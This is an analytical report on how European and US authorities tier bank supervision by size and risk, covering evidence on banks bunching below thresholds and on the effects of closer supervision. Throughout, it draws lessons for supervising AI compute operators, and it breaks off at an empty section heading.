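The ECB and the national authorities also pick out less significant banks that deserve more attention, because their failure would do a lot of damage or because they are in poor shape.

A bank is classed as high-impact because of its size, its importance to the economy, its cross-border activities or its business model. The ECB publishes a list of these banks every year. The list normally includes at least three banks from each country, which provides some coverage even where all the less significant banks are small. A small and non-complex bank cannot be on the list unless every less significant bank in its country has that status, in which case the largest one can be included.

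The national authority puts a bank on the high-risk list if it judges the bank risky, taking into account whether the bank meets its capital and leverage requirements. Supervisors update this list every quarter. They keep it confidential, probably because depositors who saw their bank on it might rush to withdraw their money. A list of high-risk compute operators should be confidential too, because thieves could use it to find companies with weak security.

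The two lists change at different speeds because a bank's importance to its region rarely changes within a few months, while its losses can grow quickly. A yearly review would probably be enough for a measure such as a compute operator's share of a country's computing capacity, but a big new customer or a change of owner should prompt an immediate review.

### How the classes set the frequency and depth of review

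European supervisors assess each bank through the Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process. They look at the bank's strategy, risks, management, capital and liquidity, then decide how much capital it needs and what it must fix. Since 2022, national authorities have used a common version of this process, developed with the ECB, for all less significant banks.

The common method includes a minimum engagement model, which sets the least that a national authority must do for each bank. The authority gives each bank a priority based on the classifications and the nature of its business. The priority determines how often the authority assesses the bank, how detailed the assessment is and how much information the bank must provide. Under guidelines from the European Banking Authority, an EU agency that writes common standards, the most important banks get a full assessment every year and the smallest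 get one at least every three years. Between assessments, supervisors monitor key figures for every bank.

A bank can meet the nine criteria for being small and non-complex and still be high-risk. Suppose two small, non-complex banks each have €2 billion in assets. One makes ordinary mortgages and has plenty of capital, so its supervisor might do a full assessment every three years. The other has bad loans and barely meets its capital requirement, so it goes on the high-risk list and its supervisor assesses it more often and in more detail.

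The model sets a minimum, and an authority can do more. A minimum is especially useful when many authorities share the job, because an authority that is short of staff or friendly with local banks can't quietly stop examining them. If several countries agreed to supervise compute operators, a shared minimum would make it harder for one country to attract operators by barely supervising them.

### How the design differs from the American one

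In the United States, a growing bank usually keeps the same agency and moves to a different team within it. The OCC, for example, supervises both small-town banks and JPMorgan Chase's main bank. In the euro area, the lead role passes from the national supervisor to the European Central Bank. National staff who know the bank can join its new Joint Supervisory Team, which should reduce the loss of knowledge, but the handover is still a big change.

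Banks in the euro area come under closer supervision much earlier in their growth than US banks do. Silicon Valley Bank was roughly twice the size of the European threshold at the end of 2019, so in the euro area the ECB would have been supervising it before its rapid growth began, though that doesn't mean the ECB would have prevented its failure. The low threshold also requires a lot of staff, because about 110 banks each have a joint team, while the Federal Reserve has dedicated teams for only eight.

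European officials also have more discretion. Most US thresholds are purely numerical, such as $100 billion in assets, whereas European officials can declare a bank important to a national economy, refuse it small-bank status or move it to ECB supervision. This lets them catch cases that fall outside the numerical thresholds, but it makes a bank's treatment harder to predict and gives banks a reason to lobby. A new compute supervisor with no record of past decisions might want to begin with numerical thresholds and a short list of exceptions, so that operators could not dispute every classification.

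In both systems, a small bank can be supervised more intensively if it is risky. In the United States, a badly managed small bank loses the longer examination cycle, but the risk indicators in the rule categories do not apply to it. The European high-risk list has no minimum size, and both the ECB and the national authority know which banks are on it. Such a list may be the most useful part of the European design for supervising compute operators. A small reseller with only a few hundred chips could be put on it for failing to verify its customers.

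Europe varies its written rules by bank size less than the United States does, where the rules change in large steps across the four categories. The international Basel capital standards are meant for banks that operate across borders, but the EU applies them to all its banks, with some relief for small ones. The current argument in Europe is mostly about whether small banks should get a simpler rulebook as well as lighter supervision.

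### The push for a simpler small-bank regime

BaFin and the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, jointly proposed a simpler regime in 2025. Simple banks with less than €10 billion in assets could opt out of the risk-based capital rules and meet a leverage ratio instead. A leverage ratio compares a bank's capital with its total assets, regardless of their risk. World Commerce Review's *Reforming EU banking regulations* discusses the proposal alongside the ECB's own ideas. *Simplification of regulations for small banks* (2026), from KZBS, Poland's association of cooperative banks, compares it to existing regimes in Switzerland, Britain and the United States.

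Suppose a bank has €2 billion of mortgages and €1 billion of business loans. Risk-based rules might count each mortgage at 35% of its value and each business loan at 100%, for a total of €1.7 billion. If the bank needs capital equal to 10.5% of that total, it must have about €179 million. Under a leverage ratio of 8%, the level of the optional US requirement, it would need 8% of the full €3 billion, or €240 million.

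The bank has to hold more capital but no longer has to weight every loan. If it then replaces €1 billion of mortgages with business loans, the risk-based requirement would rise to about €247 million, while the leverage requirement would stay at €240 million. The simpler rule therefore gives the bank less reason to avoid risk, and supervisors have to watch for shifts to riskier loans themselves.

The ECB made its own recommendations on December 11, 2025, after a task force had spent several months looking for needless complexity. According to the ECB's *Governing Council proposes simplification of EU banking rules* (2025), small banks should get a "materially simpler" regime, and more banks should qualify for it. For larger banks, the recommendations include merging several layers of capital requirements. Most of these changes need new legislation. The ECB also planned a 2026 review of how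 supervisors apply proportionality to small banks under existing law.

In April, the Eurosystem (2026), made up of the ECB and the euro area's national central banks, said that small EU banks get little relief compared with those in the United States, Britain and Switzerland, and that the relief is mostly in reporting. It proposed raising the €5 billion line, keeping both vetoes, and letting supervisors assess small banks less often and in less detail. It did not propose a special regime for medium-sized banks.

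EconoTimes' *ECB's Elderson Seeks a Wider EU Category for Small Banks* reports on a November 2026 article by Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board. Elderson proposes letting national authorities set the size limit for small banks as high as €10 billion, depending on the country's banking system and the bank's risk. He argues that a bank can grow without becoming more complex, as some German regional banks have done through mergers.

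In December 2025, more than 1,400 banks, or 75% of the lower tier, already qualified as small and non-complex. Elderson's proposed changes to the size and complexity tests would add about 150, raising the share to more than 80%. He also wants supervisors to produce more stress-test projections themselves, because nearly 1,000 of these small banks now have to run their own tests. Separate reporting changes could cut the number of data points small banks submit from about 30% of what large banks report to about 5%.

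Doubling the threshold would reclassify fairly few banks, because most are already far below it. The cut in reporting would affect many more and poses a greater risk to supervision. Supervisors monitor small banks mainly through their reports, so they would have to be confident that the remaining 5% of data points included the ones needed to detect trouble.

The €5 billion line remains the law because the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, has not yet made a formal proposal to change it. The Commission published a report on the competitiveness of EU banks on July 17, 2026, and then asked for comments. Its *Questions and answers on the Report on the competitiveness* raised the possibility of changing the criteria and thresholds for small and non-complex banks. *EU Commission cautiously frames sensitive debate on banking reforms* (Roux, 2026) reported that the Commission had left its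 options open and that legislation was expected early in 2027. In International Banker's *Europe's Banking Future* (2026), Maria Luís Albuquerque, the commissioner responsible, listed greater proportionality and simplicity among the Commission's three main goals.

Raising the size threshold would not remove the problems that any threshold creates. Eurofi's *Diversity of the EU banking sector* (2026) includes an argument that size thresholds can discourage banks from growing or lead them to restructure to qualify for easier rules. Some banks may also stay small to avoid ECB supervision. Elderson's plan would give national authorities more room for judgment, which could help with banks near the threshold but could also leave similar banks in neighboring countries with different rules.

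### Can small banks fail together?

Lighter treatment of small banks assumes that the failure of one does little damage. But many can fail at once, as they did in the American savings and loan crisis, because a single slump can hurt every bank that lends to the same kinds of customers.

Suppose there are 1,000 small banks, and each has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, about ten banks fail in an average year, and a year with thirty failures is extremely rare. Suppose instead that a slump comes one year in ten and 10% of the banks fail that year, while none fail in other years. The average is still ten a year, but the failures come a hundred at a time. A supervisor looking at one bank would see the same 1% risk in both cases.

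Spain's regional savings banks had lent heavily to property developers, and many got into trouble together after the property market collapsed in 2008. Some had become quite large, so this was not purely a small-bank crisis. The government eventually borrowed about €41 billion from the euro area's rescue fund to support the country's banks.

The Eurosystem replies that the simpler rules should also be more conservative. A small bank would do fewer calculations but would need enough capital to limit the risk of contagion, and supervisors could still exclude banks from the simpler rules if they were too risky or too important. The Eurosystem also wants a credible system for dealing with small banks that fail. The lower tier holds 15% of assets, which is a further reason to think the damage would usually be manageable.

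This is a good answer for France, where less significant banks hold 1.5% of the assets, but a weaker one for Germany and Austria, where such banks hold more than a third. Many local savings and cooperative banks there belong to institutional protection schemes, whose members support one another. These schemes work well when one bank is in trouble, but less well in a slump that hits most of the members, because the banks that are supposed to help are losing money too.

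Small compute operators could share a similar weakness. If hundreds of resellers managed their chips with the same software, one security flaw could expose the model weights and customer data at all of them. An examiner who visited each firm every three years might take a long time to notice the flaw. A supervisor could find it much sooner by asking every reseller which software it uses and testing the most common products itself.

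## Do banks hold down their size to avoid stricter treatment?

Some banks stay just below a threshold to avoid stricter treatment, but most of them seem to cross it eventually. The evidence is strongest at two US thresholds, $10 billion and $250 million in assets. It is much weaker at the thresholds for very large banks, because few banks are near them.

### How to detect bunching

Economists call an excess of firms just below a threshold "bunching". Small banks outnumber large ones, so a chart of the number of banks at each size normally slopes gently downward. If a $10 billion threshold has no effect, the slope should continue smoothly through it. If banks are avoiding the threshold, the chart will have a bump just below it and a dip just above.

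To measure the bump, researchers estimate how many banks would have been there without the threshold. They either use bank sizes from before the threshold existed or fit a smooth curve to the sizes of banks well away from it. The excess is

$$B = \sum_j (n_j - \hat{n}_j)$$

where $n_j$ is the number of banks in size band $j$ below the threshold and $\hat{n}_j$ is the number expected there. If the curve predicts 20 banks between $9 billion and $10 billion and there are actually 30, the excess is 10. Researchers usually repeat the test at round numbers with no legal significance, in case bank managers just like round numbers.

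*Effects of fixed nominal thresholds for enhanced supervision* (Hou and Warusawitharana, 2018), a Federal Reserve research note, uses a simple version of this test. Between 2003 and early 2006, an average of 10.5 banks had $8 billion to $10 billion in assets and 8.8 had $10 billion to $12 billion. Between 2015 and 2017, the averages were 22.6 and 8.1. The average ratio of banks below $10 billion to banks above it rose from 1.2 to 3.3. At $25 billion, where no rule changed, the ratio stayed at 1.4.

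The ratio of banks just below the threshold to banks just above it rose less at $50 billion, from 1.6 to 2.4. But in the later period an average of only 3.4 banks were just below that threshold and 1.8 just above, so a single bank could change the ratio a lot.

*Fear of $10 Billion* (2016), a post by Morgan and Yang on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, looked at banks with $9 billion to $11 billion in assets. In the five years or so before the Dodd-Frank Act, 48% of the quarterly observations were below $10 billion, compared with 77% afterward. The share of banks just below the threshold that crossed it and stayed above it for the next four quarters fell from about 15% before the law to about 7% after.

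At $10 billion in assets, a bank gets a new federal examiner, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). It also falls under a cap on debit card fees that cut the average fee roughly in half. Until 2018, it had to run its own yearly stress test as well.

### Regulation as a tax on profit

*Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2022) uses banks' behavior to estimate how much it would cost them to cross a size threshold. The number of banks below the threshold doesn't directly show this cost. The paper models regulation as a tax on profit that jumps at the threshold. A bank that would otherwise be slightly above the threshold can avoid the tax by shrinking a little. A much larger bank would have to give up too much business, so it pays the tax.

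In their model, each bank has a size at which it makes the most profit. A smaller bank earns more on each dollar, because it can attract the money it needs at lower interest rates, but it has fewer dollars to earn on. Let $x$ be the natural logarithm of the bank's best size divided by the threshold, which for small gaps is close to the percentage difference. A bank that shrinks to the threshold keeps a fraction $(1+x)e^{-x}$ of its best profit, while a bank that stays above it keeps $1-t$, where $t$ is the tax. The largest bank still willing to shrink is the one for which the two are equal:

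$$t = 1 - (1+x)e^{-x}$$

So researchers can work out the tax if they can use the bump and the dip to tell how far above the threshold banks will still shrink. Alvero and colleagues fitted the model to US bank sizes between mid-2010 and mid-2018. They estimated a tax of 0.41% of annual profit at $10 billion and a further 0.11% at $50 billion. The largest bank willing to shrink to the $10 billion threshold would otherwise have had about $11.0 billion in assets. For the $50 billion threshold, the figure was about $52.4 billion.

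A bank with $50 billion in assets pays both taxes, or 0.52% of its profit. The banks in the sample earned about 1.6% of their assets a year, so the cost is

$$\$50\text{ billion} \times 1.6\% \times 0.52\% = \$4.16\text{ million a year}$$

The cost, about $4.2 million, would pay for 52 compliance officers at $80,000 each. Only about $0.9 million of it comes from the $50 billion threshold. For a bank with $10 billion in assets, the cost is about $660,000 a year.

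The estimate at $10 billion is fairly precise, but the true figure at $50 billion could be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.2%. Alvero and colleagues also tested the method where they expected no effect, at $20 billion and $40 billion, and at the two real thresholds before the Dodd-Frank Act. All of those estimates were close to zero. After Congress loosened the rules in 2018, the estimated tax at $10 billion fell to 0.22%, and the one at $50 billion nearly disappeared. These later estimates use only six quarters of data, but a decline is what looser rules should produce.

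### How far above a threshold will a firm still shrink?

A simpler formula shows how the size of the tax affects avoidance. Suppose a firm that strays a fraction $x$ from its best size loses $k x^2$ of its profit. The loss depends on the square because a small change near the best size hardly matters, while a large one is expensive. The firm shrinks to the threshold if this loss is less than the tax:

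$$k x^2 < t \quad\text{so}\quad x < \sqrt{t/k}$$

With $k = 1$, a 0.11% tax makes firms shrink if they would otherwise be up to about 3% above the threshold. A 0.52% tax raises that to about 7%. These figures are illustrative and don't come from Alvero and colleagues. Their formula is close to $k = \tfrac{1}{2}$, which gives wider ranges of almost 5% for the 0.11% tax and 9% for the 0.41% tax. The 7% figure assumes that all the requirements begin at one threshold, but a bank near $50 billion already pays the 0.41% and can avoid only the other 0.11% by shrinking.

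Because the range grows with the square root of the requirement's cost, a requirement that costs four times as much only doubles the range. If a government split one large step into four equal smaller ones, the range at each threshold would be half as wide. The total profit firms give up to stay below the thresholds would also fall by half, assuming firms are spread evenly around them. This is an argument for several modest tiers over one large step.

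The formula also suggests that low thresholds cause more avoidance than high ones, because compliance costs are partly fixed. Suppose examinations cost a GPU reseller $200,000 a year and it makes $2 million in profit. That is equivalent to a 10% tax on profit, and with $k = 1$ the reseller would shrink by up to about 30% to avoid it. If supervision costs a hyperscaler $20 million out of $50 billion in profit, the equivalent tax is 0.04%, and the hyperscaler would shrink by up to about 2%.

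The model treats each bank's best size as fixed, but most banks grow. A bank growing 5% a year takes about two years to get from $10 billion to $11 billion, so it might hold back for two years and then cross. An AI cloud company that doubles every year would pass through the same range in about seven weeks. It would have little reason to hold back unless supervision cost it a much larger share of its profit than it costs banks.

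### Why banks report higher costs

Banks' own estimates of what the Dodd-Frank Act costs them are higher. Those collected by Alvero and colleagues include 0.9% of profit, based on JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup, and 9.9%, from a *Bank Director* magazine survey of ten banks. The researchers suspect that banks exaggerate to win looser rules. In their model, a 9.9% tax starting at $10 billion in assets would keep banks at the threshold even if they would otherwise have $17 billion. The actual distribution of bank sizes suggests that banks hold down their size only if they would otherwise have less than about $11 billion.

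However, the surveys and the model measure slightly different things. A survey can include costs that the law imposes on banks of every size, while bunching reflects only the costs that begin at the threshold. The model also subtracts any benefit a bank gets from the rules, such as cheaper funding because investors trust it more.

Staying small may also hurt banks more than the model assumes. Shareholders may dislike a bank that stops growing, and customers it turns away may never come back. If so, banks would accept a fairly high cost of crossing the threshold before they shrank to avoid it, and the true cost would be more than 0.41% of profit.

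The 2016 Liberty Street Economics post cites an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that the cap on debit card fees costs banks with more than $10 billion in assets a total of about $10 billion a year. Those banks then held roughly $13 trillion in assets. If the loss were proportional to assets, a bank with $10 billion would lose more than $7 million a year, over ten times the $660,000 in the model. This is only a rough check, because debit card income varies a lot between banks, but the gap is large enough to matter. It suggests that the 0.41% is probably a better measure of how much banks will do to avoid the threshold than of what the rules cost them.

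Alvero and colleagues compared spending on staff, lawyers, auditors and data processing at banks above and below $10 billion in assets, and found almost no increase caused by the law. This doesn't settle the question, because banks that shrink to avoid the rules distort the comparison, and some costs, such as having to hold more capital, don't appear as expenses.

### What happened when the thresholds moved

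If banks are avoiding the rules, the bump should move when the threshold does. The Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks under the 2019 Tailoring Framework* (April 2026) tested this with data from 2016 to 2023, a period that includes the switch from the single $50 billion threshold to four categories starting at $100 billion.

Before the change, about three-quarters of the observations between $40 billion and $60 billion were below $50 billion. Afterward, banks bunched less below $50 billion and crossed it about twice as often. A new cluster appeared below $100 billion, mostly at around $90 billion. These banks may have wanted room for a sudden inflow of deposits. The effect at $250 billion was weaker. The Cleveland Fed suggests this is because crossing $100 billion brings new kinds of requirements, while crossing $250 billion mostly tightens existing ones.

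Banks still grew across the new thresholds. Five crossed $100 billion after the change, compared with four before it, and four crossed $250 billion, compared with two. These numbers are too small to show whether the thresholds slowed banks' growth. Pandemic relief payments and inflation also made banks larger during those years. Because the data are quarterly, a bank that stayed at $90 billion from 2020 through 2023 would count sixteen times. The Cleveland Fed did not test the $700 billion threshold because only six banks were near it.

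Banks were still waiting below the thresholds in 2025. Advisor Perspectives (2025) counted six regional banks just below $100 billion and five within $50 billion of the $250 billion threshold. Some may have been hoping that regulators would raise the thresholds, and American Banker's *Will regulators lift $100B threshold?* describes growing optimism that they would raise the $100 billion one. A bank that expects a higher threshold has a reason to wait even if it could easily afford to comply with the current rules. Compute operators would have the same reason to wait if a government debated raising their threshold.

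Bunching is not always bad. The 2016 Liberty Street Economics post quotes Jeremy Stein, a former Fed governor, who compared capital requirements that rise with size to a progressive tax on bank size. If very large banks are dangerous because they are large, a rule that discourages growth may be useful. This argument is weaker for AI chips because, while chips are scarce, those that one operator decides not to buy will probably go to another, which may be under lighter supervision.

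### Slowing down, then buying another bank

Not every study finds that banks limit their growth to avoid stricter treatment. Fuster, Plosser and Vickery (2021), in *Does CFPB Oversight Crimp Credit?*, studied how CFPB oversight affects banks, using the $10 billion cutoff and changes in the intensity of regulation over time. A summary of the paper on Liberty Street Economics reports no evidence that banks just below $10 billion grow more slowly; if anything, they grow slightly faster.

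By contrast, Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, found that banks just below the thresholds grew more slowly and charged more for commercial loans.

Part of the explanation may be that banks slow their growth as they approach the threshold and then speed it up as they cross. Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti (2021), in *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry*, found this pattern at $10 billion. Banks slowed down mainly by taking in fewer new deposits, and sped up by buying other banks. Of 93 banks that had reached $8 billion before 2015, only three were still below $10 billion at the end of 2016. Banks can still cluster below the threshold because others keep growing into that range.

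Average growth rates can hide this pattern. Suppose ten banks each have $9.5 billion in assets and would normally grow 6% in a year. Eight of them hold their growth to 3% to stay below $10 billion, while the other two buy smaller banks and grow 30%. Average growth is 8.4%, above the normal 6%, even though most of the banks are holding back. A count of banks on each side of the threshold would show the bunching.

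The findings also depend on the comparison group. Ballew and colleagues point out that in Bouwman's study, banks with $7 billion to $10 billion in assets increased their lending more slowly than smaller banks but faster than larger ones. In their own study, they found that banks near the threshold held fewer new securities but did not cut lending.

More recent data also show how much acquisitions matter. *What Explains Bank Asset Growth Since the Global Financial Crisis?* (Marsh and Jacobs, 2026) followed banks that had less than $10 billion in assets in mid-2010. By the end of 2024, 61 of them had crossed $10 billion, including four that had passed $50 billion.

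| Banks below $10 billion in 2010 | Median yearly growth | Median yearly growth without mergers |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed below $10 billion | 4.9% | 4.3% |
| Crossed $10 billion but not $50 billion | 9.9% | 4.6% |
| Crossed $50 billion | 17% | about 7% |

Without mergers, the 57 banks in the middle group grew only slightly faster than those that stayed small. Most of the banks that stayed small were never close to $10 billion, so the table does not show that the threshold caused the mergers. Marsh and Jacobs think it probably encouraged them, because a bank that must pay the fixed costs of compliance would rather spread them over a much larger business.

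This can make banks less safe. Ballew and colleagues found that banks bought larger and riskier targets when they made acquisitions to get past the threshold, and that banks waiting below it were less profitable. A compute operator could also jump a threshold by buying a rival or taking over a large data center. Its new supervisors would then have to get to know two companies at once, while those companies were combining their systems and staff. Supervisors could reduce this problem by requiring advance notice of any purchase that would take an operator over the threshold.

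### A threshold that changed how often examiners came

The Community Reinvestment Act encourages US banks to lend in the communities where they operate, including poorer areas, and supervisors examine how well each bank does this. A 1995 reform simplified these examinations for banks with less than $250 million in assets. Examiners assessed these banks every five years instead of every two, using one fairly simple lending test. Larger banks faced a more thorough lending test and two further tests, and had to publish data on where they made small business loans.

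Cespedes, Nickerson and Parra (2022), in *Strategically Staying Small*, found clear bunching below $250 million between 1996 and 2004. Using bank sizes before the reform as the baseline, they estimated an excess of 598 bank-years, or about 66 banks a year. Using a fitted smooth curve instead, they estimated 410 bank-years, or about 46 banks a year. They found no bunching at $250 million before the reform, or at $150 million or $350 million after it.

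After the reform, yearly growth at banks that had between $200 million and $250 million in assets in 1994 fell by 4.4 percentage points relative to other banks below $350 million, and by 2.4 points relative to banks of every size. Both figures are large, since the average bank in the study grew by about 6% a year after inflation.

Some of the harm fell on borrowers. Banks just below the threshold became 1.3 to 2.2 percentage points more likely to reject mortgage applications of the kind the law was meant to encourage, and other nearby banks did not make up the difference. Cespedes and her coauthors warn in *Strategically Staying Small*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog summary of the research, that extending the law to more institutions could lead them to avoid oversight too. AI cloud customers might suffer similarly if an operator just below a threshold delayed adding capacity.

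In 2005, supervisors raised the threshold for most of the stricter requirements from $250 million to $1 billion. Banks stopped bunching below $250 million but did not start bunching below $1 billion. Cespedes and colleagues suggest that banks near $1 billion had already built the systems they needed for the stricter tests, so they had little to gain by staying small. If so, the initial cost of preparing for supervision deters firms more than the continuing cost of complying with it. But banks that stayed below $250 million made more profitable loans, which suggests that the stricter treatment also had a continuing cost. The researchers could not determine which cost mattered more.

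If setup costs are the main deterrent, a compute supervisor could reduce avoidance by having operators below the threshold keep the same basic records as those above it. Operators would then have less to set up when they crossed the threshold. This would add to the burden on small firms, so the records would have to be simple.

### European banks that avoided a new supervisor

European governments agreed in December 2012 to put the ECB in charge of supervising large euro area banks. The €30 billion threshold applied to a bank's assets at the end of 2013, which gave banks a year to shrink. *Seeking My Supervisor* (Ben-David, Cerulli and colleagues, 2018) examines how banks used that year.

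Eight banks that had been above €30 billion at the end of 2012 were below it a year later. Two had split into separate companies, but the ECB decided to supervise the resulting groups anyway. The other six stayed with their national supervisors. One of the six had moved part of its business into another company and fell from €30.5 billion to €26.0 billion. The other five reported declines in items such as loans, derivatives and fixed assets.

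The researchers also compared banks just above the threshold with banks much too small or too large to be affected. Banks with €30 billion to €32 billion in assets shrank by almost 20% in 2013 relative to this comparison group. The researchers found no similar change at €15 billion or €40 billion, or around €30 billion in the years before and after.

Part of the shrinkage came from accounting, because several banks reclassified loans as bad and set money aside for future losses on them. If a bank sets aside €1 billion this way, its reported assets fall by €1 billion even though it hasn't collected a loan or turned away a customer.

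Ben-David and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to avoid the ECB, which banks expected to be stricter and less open to local political influence than national supervisors. Some of the banks may have had other reasons. European banks were generally shrinking in 2013, and the ECB's planned detailed review of large banks' loans gave them another reason to admit losses early. But these pressures also applied to larger banks, whereas the unusual drop was concentrated near €30 billion. The main weakness of the evidence is that it covers few banks, so one or two with unrelated problems could change the result.

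Avoidance also makes it harder to measure the effect of supervision. The six shrinking banks are in the nationally supervised group, so comparing that group with banks under the ECB makes the difference in growth look too small. In a simple comparison, ECB supervision reduced bank assets by an estimated 7.2%. When Ben-David and colleagues gave less weight to banks that had probably shrunk on purpose, the estimate rose to 9.2%.

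### Avoiding rules or avoiding supervisors?

At most of these thresholds, the written rules and the supervision change together, so bunching alone cannot show which one a bank is avoiding.

| Threshold | Change in written rules | Change in supervision |
|---|---|---|
| $250 million, 1996 to 2004 | More tests, published data on small business loans | Examination every two years instead of five |
| $10 billion, from 2010 | Cap on debit card fees, stress test until 2018 | CFPB examinations |
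| $50 billion, 2010 to 2018 | Stricter capital and liquidity rules, stress tests, plans for failure | Closer Federal Reserve supervision |
| $100 billion, from 2020 | Category IV requirements | Large-bank program instead of the regional one |
| €30 billion, from 2014 | Few changes | ECB instead of the national authority |

In 2018, Congress ended the stress test at the $10 billion threshold but kept the fee cap and CFPB oversight, and the estimated cost fell by about half. This suggests that the stress test was a large part of what banks were avoiding, although the estimates are too imprecise to be sure that the cost fell by that much. Fuster and colleagues found no sign that banks slowed their growth to escape CFPB oversight. Hou and Warusawitharana cite a study by Kay, Manuszak and Vojtech, which found that the fee cap did not lead banks to stay below $10 billion either, and that banks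 passed its cost on to customers through other fees. Banks do bunch below $10 billion, but researchers have not established which requirement causes it.

The European case is the best evidence that banks will shrink to avoid a supervisor, because the capital rules were largely the same on both sides of the €30 billion threshold and the main difference was who would enforce them. The case does not show that banks would do as much to avoid more frequent visits from a supervisor they already know. Evidence from the $250 million threshold is more relevant to that question, but the tests also became stricter there.

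A new compute supervisor would be more like the ECB in 2013, because operators would have no experience of how strict it was. Some would probably try to avoid supervision, and many could do so without giving up any business, by leasing chips instead of buying them or by dividing their chips among several subsidiaries. US bank rules address this kind of splitting by applying the $10 billion threshold to the whole group, and the ECB addressed it by continuing to supervise the banks that had split up. A compute supervisor could likewise count all the chips that a group controls. It could also use figures from before the announcement to decide which operators to supervise first, so that operators would not have a year to rearrange their accounts.

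## Does closer supervision change what firms do?

Closer supervision seems to make banks safer, especially those already in poor condition. A few studies have separated its effect from that of the written rules, though mostly at small and medium-sized American banks.

Many people doubt that supervision works. *Supervising failing banks* (2026), a slide presentation, lists the main complaints: supervisors miss risks, delay acting on the ones they find, and restrict lending too much. These doubts are hard to settle because supervisors spend the most time on the banks that worry them. In a simple comparison, *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) found that banks that got more hours of supervision had more bad loans and less stable earnings, but this doesn't show that supervision harmed them. To measure the effect of supervision, a study needs to compare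 banks that got more or less attention for reasons unrelated to their condition.

### An office that lost its supervisors

In September 1983, the office that supervised savings and loan associations, or thrifts, in Texas and four nearby states moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Thirty-seven of the 48 people in its supervision division resigned instead of moving. Only two of those who stayed worked in the field, and they divided almost 500 thrifts. Later in the thrift crisis, three thrifts per supervisor was considered the normal maximum.

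*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) compared federally chartered thrifts in states that had lost supervisors with thrifts elsewhere under the same federal rules. The thrifts that lost supervisors raised their risky real estate investments by about 7 percentage points of total assets. They also grew faster and used accounting tricks to make their capital look higher. More of them failed, and each failure cost the government more, partly because officials took longer to close insolvent thrifts.

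Hiring replacements was slow. In 1986 the national thrift regulator brought in 250 people from other districts for six weeks, according to slides by Kandrac and Schlusche. In an earlier version of the paper, Kandrac and Schlusche (2017) report that the extra risk-taking stopped after the outside staff arrived.

A regional property boom could explain some of this, but similar commercial banks in the same states, which had a different supervisor, did not behave this way. The thrifts still had many of their examiners, who worked for a separate federal office and could check the accounts but not demand corrections. Examinations also became less frequent, so the effect of losing supervisors can't be fully separated from the effect of having fewer examinations. Still, the episode suggests that collecting reports does little good if nobody acts on them.

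The thrifts had almost no supervision for about two years, just after Congress had allowed them to make new kinds of loans. This is strong evidence that having some supervision matters, but it is little help in comparing a visit every 12 months with one every 18.

### Examinations three months closer together

Rezende and Wu (2013), in *The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance*, studied that smaller difference, using data from 1994 to 2012. The size limit for the 18-month examination cycle was $250 million in assets for most of that time and $500 million from 2007. They kept only banks that had good ratings and enough capital, and that met every other condition for the longer cycle, so size alone decided how often examiners had to visit. On average, the gap between examinations was 98 days shorter just above the limit than just below it. The effect of a day is then

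$$\text{effect per day} = \frac{\text{jump in the outcome at the size limit}}{\text{jump in days between examinations}}$$

When examinations were 100 days closer together, bad loans fell by 0.64 percentage points as a share of all loans, from an average of about 1%. Yearly profit as a share of shareholders' equity rose by 1.68 percentage points, from an average of about 12%. The banks' interest margins hardly changed, so the extra profit probably came from avoiding losses. Three years later the effect on profit had disappeared, but bad loans were still 0.43 points lower.

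The direction of these effects is more believable than their size, which looks too large. A visit three months sooner would have to prevent more than half of the bad loans at banks that were already in good condition. Effects are also hard to measure at the $250 million limit, because examinations under the Community Reinvestment Act became stricter at the same size from 1996 to 2004. Cespedes and colleagues found banks bunching just below that limit, though Rezende and Wu saw no bunching in the four years they checked. Rezende and Wu tried to remove other effects of size by comparing each limit in the years when it governed examinations with the years when it did not. But the Community Reinvestment Act threshold moved in 2005, shortly before the examination limit did, so this comparison can't fully separate their effects.

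Another reason to expect that it matters how often banks are examined is that examiners' findings about a bank stop being a useful guide to its condition after roughly 18 months to three years, and sooner if the bank is in trouble.

Emmons (2012), of the St. Louis Fed, pointed out in comments on an earlier draft that the study covered community banks and offered no general evidence about large ones. Rezende and Wu also say their results may not apply to banks much smaller or larger than the size limits they studied. The study still suggests that a longer examination cycle has a drawback even when only well-run small banks qualify for it.

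### A large bank in a small district

Staff in each of the Federal Reserve's twelve districts, whose boundaries date from the 1910s, seem to give extra attention to the district's largest banks. At the end of 2014, the largest bank in the St. Louis district had $26 billion in assets, while the fifth-largest in the New York district had $516 billion.

Hirtle and colleagues used this accident of geography. They took banks that were among the five largest in their district, or close to it in size, and matched each with two similar banks that were not among the largest in another district. The top banks got roughly twice as many supervisory hours as their matches. Between 1991 and 2014:

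- their share of bad loans was about 25% lower;
- their earnings varied about 40% less;
- their profits were about the same, and they did not grow significantly more slowly.

The gap in bad loans was widest during industry downturns, when a bank failure does the most harm. Hirtle and colleagues estimate that 20% more supervisory hours goes with 9% to 10% less variation in earnings. That is comparable, in terms of a bank's chance of default, to extra capital worth 1.5% to 2% of its assets, although they warn against treating hours as a replacement for capital.

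How much extra attention the top banks got is uncertain. A 2016 post on Liberty Street Economics, based on an early draft of the paper, estimated that they got only 15% to 50% more supervisory hours. If that estimate is closer to the truth, each additional hour had a larger effect than the later version implies. The matched banks may also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't see, such as how much competition they faced.

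The top banks did not receive significantly more formal findings than their matches, and they were not more likely to have a chief risk officer. The effect may come through ordinary conversations between supervisors and managers, but Hirtle and colleagues could not identify which of the supervisors' actions worked. Anyone copying the system would therefore not know which parts to copy.

All the matched banks had less than about $100 billion in assets, because any bank comparable to the largest ones is also among the top-ranked in its own district. The study therefore can't show whether the Federal Reserve's standing teams at the eight largest banks are worth their cost.

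### When the supervisor changed

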